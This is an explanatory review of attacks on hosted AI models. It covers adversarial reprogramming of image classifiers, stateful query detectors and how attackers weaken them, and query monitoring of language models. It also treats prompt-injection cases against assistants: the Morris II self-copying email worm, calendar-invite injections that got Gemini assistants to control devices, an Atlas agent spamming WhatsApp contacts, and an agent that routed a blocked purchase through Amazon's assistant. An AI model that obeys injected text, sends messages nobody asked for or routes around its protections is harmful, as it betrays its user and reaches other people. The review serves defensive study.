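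These results do not make BAR a clinical tool. Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour and interviews, and Dong and colleagues note that nobody has yet developed an effective biomarker for it. About half the people in the test data were autistic, compared with about 1% of the population. Among 1,000 people from the general population, a test that was right for 70% of autistic people and 70% of everyone else, roughly BAR's accuracy on ResNet-50, would flag 7 of the 10 who are autistic and 297 who are not. Results on pooled scans can also hide weaknesses. Eslami, Mirjalili and colleagues (2019) point out in *ASD-DiagNet* that an earlier method was 70% accurate on the whole database but averaged only 52% when its developers trained and tested it separately at each of 17 scanning sites. The developers attributed the drop to the small number of scans per site.

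### Was anything stolen?

Tsai and colleagues paid both companies for the computation they used. In a guest post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Alex Shepherd nevertheless takes the tests as confirming the 2018 warning about risks to service providers, and describes reprogramming as relatively simple and cost-effective. The tests do confirm that an ordinary customer can make a hosted classifier do a different job. A thief would have a reason to do this only if the queries were free or underpriced for the new task, the program were cheap to find, the task were worth doing, and no lawful model could do it for less.

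On Clarifai's 2026 price list, a ready-made classifier costs $1.20 per thousand requests and a custom one $3.20, so someone who reprograms the ready-made classifier would save $2 per thousand pictures. An adversarial program that cost $31.68 would pay for itself after 15,840 pictures, or somewhat sooner if one counts the $4 an hour that Clarifai charges for training a custom model. Clarifai would still receive its usual price for each request and would do no more computing than for an ordinary photograph, but it might lose the sale of the more expensive custom classifier.

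Free allowances give a thief a better opportunity. Clarifai's free plan allows up to 1,000 calls a month, so one account would take 27 months to make the 26,400 queries behind the retina program. Custom Vision's free tier includes 10,000 predictions a month, according to Microsoft's *limits and quotas*, only 230 fewer than the autism program needed. But it also accepts 5,000 training images per project, so the same user could upload the 930 brain images and train an autism classifier directly, as the service intends. Tsai and colleagues did not report how well this would work. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* warns that the service is not ideal for detecting subtle differences between images, so direct training might give poor results too.

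The program was cheap to find in 2020, at least for someone who already had labelled images. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* tested BAR again in 2026 on satellite images of ten kinds of land, with 160 images for training and 8,100 for testing. On Clarifai, BAR reached 68.1% accuracy for $48.10, including $9.70 to classify the test images, and each further image would cost extra. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts both images and text, BAR reached 59.1% for $72.20, while asking GPT-4o to classify the images gave 59.4% for $14.60. In one example, GPT-4o's answer mentioned the pattern added to a picture of a flower but was still based on the flower. A frame is of little use to someone who wants to misuse a model like this, since a plain request works just as well.

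The 2026 researchers also proposed a cheaper method. They sent each training image to the service once, trained a layer on top of a free local network to imitate the service's scores, and then reprogrammed the local network using exact gradients. With Clarifai as the service, this gave 83.2% accuracy for $0.20, and later images required no queries. Any theft here would be of what the provider's model has learned, because the provider does hardly any computing.

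Even that knowledge may not help much, since a free local network that the researchers adapted without any service got 80.1% on the same satellite images. The commercial model helps more when labels are very scarce. With only four labelled images per class, the local network fell to 59.7%, while BlackVIP, a method that keeps querying a hosted model, reached 69.3%.

The weakest part of the theft argument is the claim that there is no cheaper lawful model. Even in 2020, anyone could download ResNet-50 and reprogram it with white-box access. This gave better results than any of the commercial tests, though it used more training images for the retina task. At Clarifai's current prices, $31.68 would rent a basic graphics processor for 48 hours, far longer than Englert and Lazić needed for their digit programs. Free models have also improved on the retina task. Abidalkareem and colleagues combined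 five standard image networks and trained them on a different retina collection. The combined model graded 29,857 images from the collection used in 2020 with 78.4% accuracy. The researchers had first removed the poorest images, so the comparison with Clarifai is only approximate.

A thief would gain little from a retina grader that may do no better than always answering "no disease", although one that worked well would be valuable. Theft therefore makes no economic sense for these tasks. A provider could still object to someone using a nudity filter for medical diagnosis.

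### An ordinary way to adapt models

Researchers who use the technique for legitimate purposes have mostly dropped the word "adversarial" and call it model reprogramming, or visual reprogramming or visual prompting when the inputs are images. Its appeal is that one large model can serve many tasks, since the user stores only a small program and a label table for each. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025), which applies the idea to a model that matches images with text, cites work on reprogramming speech models to classify time series, adapting English speech recognition to other languages, and using language models to represent molecules.

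Recent work suggests that the frame itself often matters less than how the user reads the answers. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, leave the frame at its starting value and send each training image through the network once. An ImageNet classifier gives 1,000 scores per image, and most earlier methods used only the top label or a few of the highest scores. Li and colleagues use all of them. They calculate the average scores μ_c for each class c in the new task and a matrix Σ that records how scores vary among images of the same class. For a new image with scores z, they choose the class with the largest value of

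z^T Σ⁻¹ μ_c − ½ μ_c^T Σ⁻¹ μ_c + log π_c

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. Roughly speaking, the image goes to the class whose average scores are closest to its own, with less weight on differences that are common within a class. The rule is a form of linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936.

This method averaged 68.6% on twelve image tasks with a small ImageNet network. The best earlier label mapping that did not need gradients averaged 46.7%, even with a frame trained for 200 passes through the data. Training both the frame and the label mapping with gradients gave 56.3%. On photographs of house numbers, the new method scored 72.3% and gradient training scored 82.1%. Training the frame for 20 passes raised the new method's score to 77.0%, so changing the input still helps on some tasks.

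The method also needs far fewer queries than BAR, because it sends each training image once and makes one further pass over a validation set to choose a setting. At Microsoft's 2020 price, 930 training images would cost $1.86 instead of $20.46, and a provider would see no repeated images. The saving may not apply to every service, because the method draws on 1,000 scores per image and Clarifai's moderation service has only five labels.

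## A detector that remembers past queries, 2022

An attacker who can only query a classifier has to send it many nearly identical pictures to learn how to improve an adversarial program. A provider that records past queries can look for that repetition. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, tested a detector that does this and bans the accounts it catches. The attacker would have lost between 73 and 2,266 accounts to finish one program, depending on the task and on how the attacker prepared. The researchers knew of no earlier defence shown to work against black-box reprogramming.

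They took the detector from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), which introduced it to catch evasion attacks. In an evasion attack, someone changes a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who doesn't have the network's parameters needs thousands of similar queries for this too. Chen and colleagues called the detector stateful because it stores past queries and looks for patterns across them. A stateless detector judges each query alone, so it cannot detect that someone has sent many near-copies of the same picture.

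### How the detector works

The detector sits in front of the classifier and keeps a separate record for each account. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), most defences of this type combine a way of summarising queries, a store of past summaries, a similarity threshold and a penalty.

A small neural network, the similarity encoder, does the summarising. It turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Comparing raw pixels would be slow and unreliable, since a slight shift or rotation changes almost every pixel. Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of ImageNet photographs. If D is the distance between the two lists, the loss for a pair is

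½D² when both photographs show the same kind of object, and

½ max(0, 1 − D)² when they show different kinds.

Training therefore pulls photographs of the same kind together and pushes other pairs at least 1 apart. The encoders were only about 63% accurate at this. Chen and colleagues had used a narrower definition, counting two pictures as similar only if one was an altered copy of the other.

The detector saves the 256 numbers for every query. Once it has stored 50 queries from an account, it measures the distance from each new query to all the stored ones and averages the 50 smallest distances. Chen and colleagues chose the number of neighbours, k = 50, by experiment. Averaging over more neighbours lets the provider set a looser threshold without causing more false alarms, but the gain levels off at around 50, and a larger k delays the first possible alarm.

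If the average distance falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The provider sets the threshold so that 0.1% of a collection of harmless pictures would trigger an alarm if streamed through the detector in random order. Zheng and colleagues used the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, so about 50 would trigger an alarm.

After an alarm, the provider closes the account. Chen and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting for a random number of further queries first, so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered the alarm. The attacker then opens a new account, which the provider cannot link to the old one. To imitate this, the researchers emptied the store after every alarm and let the attack continue. The number of alarms is therefore the number of accounts the attacker loses.

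### Counting the alarms

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack on their own copies of two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. The attack's two tasks were grading diabetic retinopathy, which Tsai and colleagues had also used in 2020, and sorting photographs of skin lesions into seven types.

Reprogramming AlexNet for the retina task took 110,400 queries and set off 1,810 alarms. Each alarm needs 50 stored queries and a new one, so there can be at most one alarm for every 51 queries. The researchers report alarms as a share of that maximum:

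51 × 1,810 / 110,400 = 83.6%

The share ranged from 82.9% to 97.1% when the attacker worked directly on the target, and from 68.4% to 89.1% when the attacker first prepared the program on a surrogate, a model they controlled. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the number of queries per alarm.

| Task and target | Preparation | Queries | Alarms | Share of maximum (%) | Accuracy (%) | Queries per account |
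|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, AlexNet | None | 110,400 | 1,810 | 83.6 | 77.5 | 61 |
| Retina, ResNet-50 | None | 110,400 | 1,794 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 62 |
| Skin, AlexNet | None | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1 | 79.7 | 53 |
| Retina, AlexNet | Surrogate | 14,400 | 208 | 73.7 | 80.0 | 69 |
| Retina, ResNet-50 | Surrogate | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 75 |
| Retina, ResNet-50 | Surrogate | 26,400 | 461 | 89.1 | 82.2 | 57 |
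| Skin, ResNet-50 | Surrogate | 4,680 | 73 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 64 |

A figure of 83.6% means that an account lasted 61 queries on average, when the minimum was 51, not that 16.4% of the attack got past the detector. Even in the detector's worst result, 68.4%, an account lasted only 75 queries. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends mostly on how many queries the attack takes.

The published query counts may be too low for a complete attack. The retina attack used 45 trial directions per picture, which means 46 queries, and the published count of 110,400 is exactly 46 queries for each of 2,400 pictures, the size of the test set. But the researchers say they trained on 3,000 pictures, ten times over, which would take 1.38 million queries and, at the same rate of alarms, about 22,600 accounts. The counts for the skin task show the same pattern.

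### A price in accounts

An attacker with enough accounts can still get a working program despite the detector, but has to pay for the accounts as well as the queries. At Clarifai's $1.20 per thousand, 110,400 queries cost about $132. If each account costs $1 to set up, the 1,810 bans bring the total to about $1,940. At five cents per account, the total is $223. With a ban every 61 queries, the 2020 autism program on Microsoft's service would have used up about 170 accounts on top of its $20.46 in query fees.

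Free allowances complicate this calculation, because an account that survives for 61 queries never reaches the monthly limit of Clarifai's free plan. An attacker who has to keep opening accounts on a service like this would pay nothing for the queries, so the whole defence depends on how hard it is to open an account.

Preparing on a surrogate makes the attack much cheaper. In the AlexNet retina case, the attacker trained the program on ResNet-50 with full white-box access, then used 14,400 queries to adapt it to AlexNet. The attacker lost 208 accounts instead of 1,810, and accuracy rose slightly, from 77.5% to 80.0%. At $1 per account, the total cost drops to about $225. Both networks were trained on the same photographs, so ResNet-50 probably helped the attacker more than a real surrogate would.

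Zheng and colleagues do not report how accurate the surrogate's program was on AlexNet before any adaptation. If the program already worked reasonably well, an attacker could skip the adaptation, and the detector would have no search to find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring queries cannot reveal an attack prepared entirely offline, and they recommend combining their detector with a separate defence for that case.

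Needing 208 accounts is probably a serious obstacle for someone who wants a retina grader and could download ResNet-50 for free. Clarifai's price list allows a saving of $2 per thousand pictures, so a program that cost $225 would pay for itself only after about 113,000 pictures. A well-funded group might not be deterred. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites Anthropic's report of a campaign to copy its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

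### Honest customers who set off the alarm

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces many false alarms on a busy service, because it applies to every honest query. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, note that a model can receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day. If a service handled 10 million honest queries a day, the detector would flag 10,000 of them. The whole AlexNet retina attack, carried out on the same day, would add 1,810 alarms, so about 15% of all alarms would be genuine. With a surrogate, the attack would add only 208, or 2% of the total. A provider that banned an account at every alarm would, in the surrogate case, ban about 48 honest customers for each account the attacker lost.

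Individual customers would also notice false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of at least one, if the alarms occur at random. Chen and colleagues concede that a provider may need a rate below 0.1%, though they note that some earlier detectors had rates of 5%.

False alarms will probably fall mainly on customers whose pictures resemble one another. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identifies chance resemblance between two pictures as a source of false alarms in detectors that compare single pairs. Averaging over 50 neighbours gives some protection against this, but it does not help a customer who sends frames from a fixed camera.

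Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this with Blacklight, a later stateful detector. They combined queries from evasion attacks with 7,000 legitimate pictures, 2,000 of which were stills from camera footage. At its default settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 31% of the legitimate pictures in one set of tests and 42% in another. Most of the false alarms came from the stills, so Blacklight must have flagged a large share of them.

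Lee and colleagues reduced these rates to 0% and 6% by adding a second check. When the detector finds a run of similar pictures, it checks how the classifier's confidence changes from one picture to the next. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so the confidence tends to drift in one direction. With pictures from a camera pointed at a street, the confidence rises and falls without a trend. The researchers tested this only on evasion attacks, but someone reprogramming a classifier also adjusts the queries in response to the answers.

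The surrogate results suggest that the reprogramming detector would also raise false alarms on some honest customers. In the AlexNet retina case, the attacker sent only six versions of each picture, yet an alarm came about every 69 queries. At most five of a query's 50 nearest neighbours can have been versions of the same picture, so at least 45 showed different retinas. The detector was apparently reacting more to a long run of retinas in similar frames than to near-copies of any one picture. An eye clinic that sent ordinary retinal photographs to a general image service might set it off too. The encoder's training makes this more likely, because it rewards treating photographs of the same kind of object as similar. Zheng and colleagues set the false-alarm rate using varied ImageNet photographs and did not test a customer whose pictures were all similar.

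### What the tests left out

The researchers measured alarms only while the attacker was searching for a program. Most of the unpaid work comes afterwards, when the attacker sends each new picture once with the finished program. The detector might still respond to these pictures because they share a frame and show similar subjects, for the reason just given, but nobody has measured this. If it does, it would flag the attacker's retinal images and the clinic's in much the same way.

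They also let the detector store an unlimited number of queries. This probably made little difference to the results, since an alarm emptied the store every 50 to 75 queries. Unlimited storage matters more against a patient attacker, because a real provider might have deleted the early queries by the time the later ones arrive. Storage is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would produce 10.8 million summaries, which would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost at most 14 cents a month to store.

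The 2022 preprint did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. The journal version, *Stateful detection of adversarial reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2023), included such a test, in which the attacker adds random noise to make the queries less alike. On the AlexNet retina task with 134,400 queries, the weakest noise cut the number of alarms from 2,266 to 1,230. It also cut the program's accuracy from 79.3% to 19.8%, about the same as guessing among five grades. Stronger noise prevented all alarms but made the program useless.

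The test shows that one clumsy countermeasure fails, which is only modest evidence that the detector can withstand an informed attacker. The attacker's search depends on seeing how the loss changes when the picture shifts by a distance of 0.1. Even the weakest noise moved the picture by about 12, so it probably drowned out the signal the attacker needed. Later research, including work by Lee and colleagues, has found that attackers can weaken detectors of this kind.

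Zheng and colleagues also estimated the cost of never setting off the alarm. If the detector stored 10,000 queries, their cheapest case would require 730,000 queries, or roughly $1,000 at the $1.50 per thousand that Google charged for its image service. That is far more than the program is likely to be worth, though again the figure holds only if the attacker has no better method.

### Other technical defences

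Before 2022, the only defence proposed specifically against reprogramming was hierarchical random switching, which changes parts of the network at random as it runs so that an attacker has no fixed structure to exploit. Its developers tested it only against attackers with white-box access. Zheng and colleagues consider such access unrealistic for a hosted service, so the method's value to a provider is unclear.

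A stateless detector would check whether each picture looks like the data the classifier normally receives. This could catch a skin lesion in a frame of coloured noise, which looks nothing like a holiday photograph. But such tests have a poor record against evasion attacks, and the 2018 experiments had shown that an attacker can make a program hard to see. A service that accepts any image also has no clear standard for what is normal.

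Other query monitors try to detect people copying a model by training an imitation on its answers. *PRADA* (2018) describes one that measures how far each new query lies from the nearest earlier query with the same label. For an honest customer, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Someone copying a model with artificial queries controls the spacing between them, which produces spikes in the distribution. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from a bell curve. According to *D-ADD* (2025), this works when an attacker mixes natural pictures with synthetic ones, but PRADA is unsuitable for several more general copying attacks. PRADA might detect a reprogramming attack, which also produces unnaturally regular spacing, but its developers designed and tested it to detect copying.

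Blacklight comes closer to what a provider would need against reprogramming. It rounds the pixel values of each submitted picture so tiny changes disappear, cuts the picture into short overlapping strips, and converts each strip into a code that an attacker cannot practically reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with an old one, Blacklight rejects the query.

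Two of Blacklight's design choices address weaknesses in the detector that Zheng and colleagues used. Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so an attacker's earlier queries still count after they open a new account. It also refuses individual queries instead of banning accounts, so a false alarm denies an honest customer one answer. Li and colleagues criticise emptying the store after each alarm, because the detector can then flag fewer than 2% of an attacker's queries. Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries in all but one type of evasion attack they tried, and it usually detected the attack within two to six queries.

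Li and colleagues did not test Blacklight on reprogramming. In principle, it could recognise a finished program, because the same frame surrounds every picture. In the 2018 counting task, the frame filled 98.5% of the image, so nearly all of the fingerprint would come from the frame. In the medical tests, it filled only 20%, which may be too little for a match.

### Query histories for language models

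Researchers have recently applied query monitoring to language models, mainly to catch people copying the models. The methods developed for images do not transfer directly. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA to text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, and it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it could not tell the two groups apart.

Liu and colleagues replaced the search for near-copies with a test of whole batches of traffic. They used a language encoder to place each query in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then compared 1,500 new queries with a sample of past honest ones. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

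average similarity among the honest queries + average similarity among the new queries − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

The result is close to zero when both groups cover the same topics in the same proportions, and it rises when the new queries are concentrated in a few topics. The provider sets the threshold by comparing samples of legitimate queries with one another, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

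Across fourteen combinations of attack and honest traffic, the method flagged 0.3% of honest batches and caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% of those in which 5% were. These results depend on a clean sample of past traffic. When 5% of that sample consisted of attack queries, the method flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

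Khilar studied attackers who use many accounts, a tactic that the 2022 detector makes more expensive. Khilar assumed that the provider had failed to link the accounts through payment or network details and had only the text of the queries. To test monitors, Khilar added 50 attacking accounts to real chat logs, each sending no more than a typical user. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor that searched for groups of accounts moving towards the same topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

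These conditions favoured detection, because attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts the monitor watched. Khilar, who calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall", found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable when attackers made up 2.5% or less. Honest users also coordinate, for example when a class works on the same homework, and a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than they do. A company testing a model from ten accounts set off the alarm about as often as an attacker did.

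Neither method directly detects unpaid or off-purpose work. A single request for a shop's chatbot to write a computer program produces no series of near-copies to detect. A batch test might detect many visitors making such requests at once, since the shop's traffic would shift from parcels towards programming. Liu and colleagues found that detection depends heavily on batch size. In a smaller set of tests, where the attacker sent 5% of the queries, their method caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

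## The assistant turned into a spambot

There is now enough evidence to test the 2018 warning that attackers might turn assistants "into spies or spam bots". An outsider can make someone else's assistant send spam only if the assistant can send messages, reads text that outsiders can write (such as incoming email), and at least sometimes mistakes that text for instructions.

Many assistants now have the necessary access. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that consumers had given AI agents access to their email (36%), messaging apps (31%) and calendars (27%). Some of those agents can probably read messages but not send them.

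A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can put a command in an email that the user wants summarised, and the assistant may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the command arrives in something the assistant reads.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks of this kind on AI browsers are likely to persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the problem is not limited to hidden commands. Suppose someone emails to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The claim may be true. Unless the assistant has some way to check such claims, it will miss genuine approvals if it ignores them all and accept forged ones if it believes them.

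Researchers tested assistants and detectors on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.3 model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, even though its user had asked only for a summary. It also replied to 49.8% of the others, so the false claim made little difference, and the main weakness was that the assistant sent unrequested replies. A version of the model trained to resist injections did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails with the claim and 85.1% of those without it. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 cruder injections that people had written for a public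 contest.

### Mail assistants in the laboratory

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated an early example of a hijacked mail assistant. They gave GPT-4 tools for reading email, looking up the user's contacts, and writing and sending messages. When the assistant read an incoming email that contained a prompt injection, it looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the email to all of them. If a recipient used a similar assistant, that assistant could then have forwarded the email in the same way.

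The researchers tested the model in a mock-up with emails and contacts prepared in advance, and no message left the test program. They set the model to give the most predictable answer each time and reported an example of its output instead of a success rate. The demonstration showed that a model would carry out the whole sequence, but not how often it would do so with varied mail.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) reports measurements of an attack that uses a self-copying message, named Morris II after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. The attack targets assistants that search the user's stored mail before writing anything and add the most relevant messages to the model's input. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant stores. When the user later asks for a draft, the search may retrieve that email. If it does, the model follows the injected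 instructions in the email and copies them into the draft, which carries them to the next person's mailbox.

The researchers write the condition for copying roughly as

G(a ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ b) → a′ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ b′

Here G is the model, ‖ joins pieces of text, and a, b, a′ and b′ are harmless text. The attacker supplies j, r and m, where j gets the model past its safety training, r is the instruction to copy, and m is the task the attacker wants done. The result of that task is p. Because j, r and m appear unchanged in the output, one assistant's output can serve as the attack on the next.

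*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts a test that used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose internal mail became public. The attack compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. If all recipients had such an assistant, a user who sent ten of these emails in a day would infect about two people. If only one recipient in ten had one, it would take about 50 emails to infect one person.

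Cohen and colleagues list spam, including propaganda and links to malicious sites, first among an attacker's possible aims. In their main test, though, the task was to collect private details from the user's other emails and add them to the outgoing message, which is closer to spying. To avoid releasing a worm, they tested the attack only on an assistant they had built themselves. Matsuoka, who reviewed the evidence up to August 2026, treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm that has been seen on public email.

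The researchers also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which blocks the model's output if it repeats too much of the input. It caught every worm in the tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, a mail service that drafted a million harmless emails a day would block 15,000 of them. Because the detector looks for copied text, it would also probably miss an injection that made the assistant write a new advertisement for each contact.

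### Attacks on commercial assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini-based assistants that Google had already released. The assistants could read a user's mail and calendar, control home appliances and open other apps on an Android phone. The researchers used only their own accounts.

An attacker who knows the victim's email address sends a calendar invitation with an injection in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the invitation may appear in the calendar automatically. When the victim asks about upcoming events, the component that reads the calendar passes the titles, including the injection, to the main model. Google had prevented the components from starting one another directly. The researchers bypassed this restriction with injections that took effect only when the user sent another message, such as a thank-you.

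The researchers describe 14 scenarios in five classes, ranging from corrupting a single conversation to opening other apps. In the tests, the assistants deleted calendar entries, opened a window, switched on a boiler and streamed video of the user over Zoom. The researchers report that 73% of the threats are high risk or worse, but their individual ratings put 10 of the 14 scenarios, or 71%, in that range. The ratings combine the possible harm with the ease of the attack, both on scales adapted from car security.

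In one scenario, called "spamming", the victim is the assistant's own user. After the user thanked it for listing the day's events, the assistant recommended investing in a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter and supplied a link. The researchers rated this a medium risk. They rated a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts as critical, but they only described how it could work, so their tests did not include an assistant that sent spam to other people.

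The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of them. Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injections. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good combination of defences would reduce the risks to levels ranging from very low to medium. They based this estimate on revised scores for the skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, so it is weak evidence of how well Google's changes work.

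A demonstration in August 2026 came closest to the spambot described in the 2018 warning. Researchers from the security firm Zenity asked Atlas, an OpenAI web browser with a built-in agent, to sign them up for a newsletter. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, an injection on a web page led the agent to send the same message to every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The message invited each contact to sign up too, so a contact who asked a similar agent to do so could have spread it further. SecurityWeek describes the messages as phishing, or attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

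Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the best protected browser agent its researchers had tested, and notes that it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. In a separate test, OpenAI's protections stopped the agent from completing a purchase on Amazon, but the agent then got Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. The protections did not stop the WhatsApp messages. A purchase may be easier to guard because it has a clear final step, whereas people send messages all day.

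Zenity had told OpenAI about the problem in January 2026. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in its ChatGPT app. It had separately announced that it would shut Atlas down on 9 August.

### How far real attacks have gone

Demonstrations by researchers greatly outnumber known crimes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. It uses "promptware" to mean injections that behave like malicious software, and it divides a full attack into seven stages. The first is getting text into the model's input and the last is doing the damage. The stages in between include surviving into later sessions and spreading to other systems.

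None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, but seven of the twelve from 2024 did, as did fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and early 2026. That makes 22 cases, although the paper's abstract gives 21 and its introduction 15. No case had more than five stages. Researchers have found longer attacks as assistants have gained tools and memory, but the survey can't establish how common such attacks are, because it covers prominent cases, most of which researchers set up themselves.

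Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into handing over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That person wrote to the agent directly rather than hijacking anyone's mail. More than half of their 36 cases involve data theft. Spam is a listed outcome only for Morris II, and phishing is listed for two other cases.

Criminals have since begun to put prompt injections in ordinary phishing emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found examples in real attacks. The senders wanted to influence what an assistant tells its user about the email, for instance in a summary, and did not try to make the assistant send anything. Mascellino does not say how many of these emails Barracuda found.

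### AkiraBot

A spammer can use a language model without hijacking anyone's assistant. *AkiraBot*, a report by the security firm SentinelOne, describes a program that posted spam through the contact forms and customer chat windows of small business websites. The spam advertised a service that supposedly improved a site's search ranking. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* puts the price at about $30 a month and calls the service a scam.

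AkiraBot downloaded text from each target website and sent it to OpenAI's service with a message template. It instructed GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages. The model returned a version of the template with a short description of the business, so the owner might think someone had looked at the site. AkiraBot then posted the message.

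SentinelOne found copies of the program dating back to September 2024. Logs across all the copies list more than 420,000 websites as targets. The logs from January 2025 alone record more than 80,000 successful posts and about 11,000 failures, so nearly 90% of the recorded attempts succeeded.

AkiraBot's operators did not need reprogramming or prompt injection because writing advertisements is an ordinary task for a general language model. A photo classifier, by contrast, can only label photographs, so an attacker has to reprogram it to do anything else. GPT-4o mini would write a sales message for anyone with an account, and the operators did not mention in their requests that the recipients had not asked for the messages. The spam broke OpenAI's rules because of how the operators distributed it.

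There is also no sign that AkiraBot's operators stole computation. Each copy of the bot contained one of two OpenAI keys, and SentinelOne does not say who owned the accounts. Whoever owned them would have paid very little. If each message took 1,000 tokens at 50 cents per million, messages for all 420,000 websites would have cost $210. Seven customers paying $30 a month would have covered that in one month.

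The operators seem to have put much more work into delivery. AkiraBot imitated an ordinary person's browser to pass captchas, and when that failed it used captcha-solving services. It also sent its traffic through many intermediary computers to hide where it came from. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had imagined a spammer who reprograms a photo service to read captchas, but AkiraBot's operators could use services set up for that purpose.

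SentinelOne found a comment from 2023 that matched one of the program's fixed templates, which suggests that the operators were spamming before they used AI. Filters can easily block messages that repeat the same wording, but the language model made the spam harder to filter by writing a different message for each website. The operators also kept changing the web address they advertised, though SentinelOne still considers those addresses the easiest thing to block.

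### Who can see the abuse

The account holder is a victim when an assistant is hijacked, but AkiraBot's account holder was presumably the spammer, unless someone had stolen the API keys. This difference affects what each party can notice.

| | Hijacked assistant | AkiraBot |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | May notice an odd reply or an unexpected sent message | Presumably ordered the spam |
| Operator of the assistant or bot | Can see the outside text and every action that follows | Is the spammer |
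| Model provider | Can see the injection and the model's response | Can see requests for marketing messages, but not where they go |
| Recipients | Get a message from someone they know | Get a tailored message from a stranger |

The operator is in the best position to catch a hijacked assistant, because it can compare what the user asked for with what the assistant did. Nassi and colleagues suggest working out what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and asking the user to confirm if the two differ. This would need extra computing and would often interrupt users, since people give assistants access to their mail so that the mail can affect what the assistant does.

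Users may see no sign of an attack. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a single email planted a false note in an agent's long-term memory. The agent didn't mention the note in its reply, but the note changed its later answers. Agents that run in the background often send their users no message. When the tested agents checked mail in the background, the attack worked in 87.5% of runs on one agent and 71.4% on another. The tests started with the email already in the inbox, so they did not show whether a spam filter would have stopped it.

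Recipients also have difficulty detecting a hijacked assistant. Brodt and colleagues note that its messages come from the victim's real account and can imitate the victim's style. Filters that judge mail by its sender would probably let them through. People who received AkiraBot's messages had a better chance of recognising them as spam, but they could not tell which company's model had written them or which key they were billed to. SentinelOne could tell because it had found the program's code.

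Limits on sending help mainly against sudden bursts. A messaging service that paused any account after 20 identical messages would have cut the Atlas attack short. The same limit would do nothing against Morris II, which spreads in emails the user was going to send anyway. It would not have caught AkiraBot's use of OpenAI either, because 420,000 requests over six months is about 1.6 a minute, which is normal for a business customer. The websites could have limited posts from a single address, but AkiraBot kept changing its apparent address.

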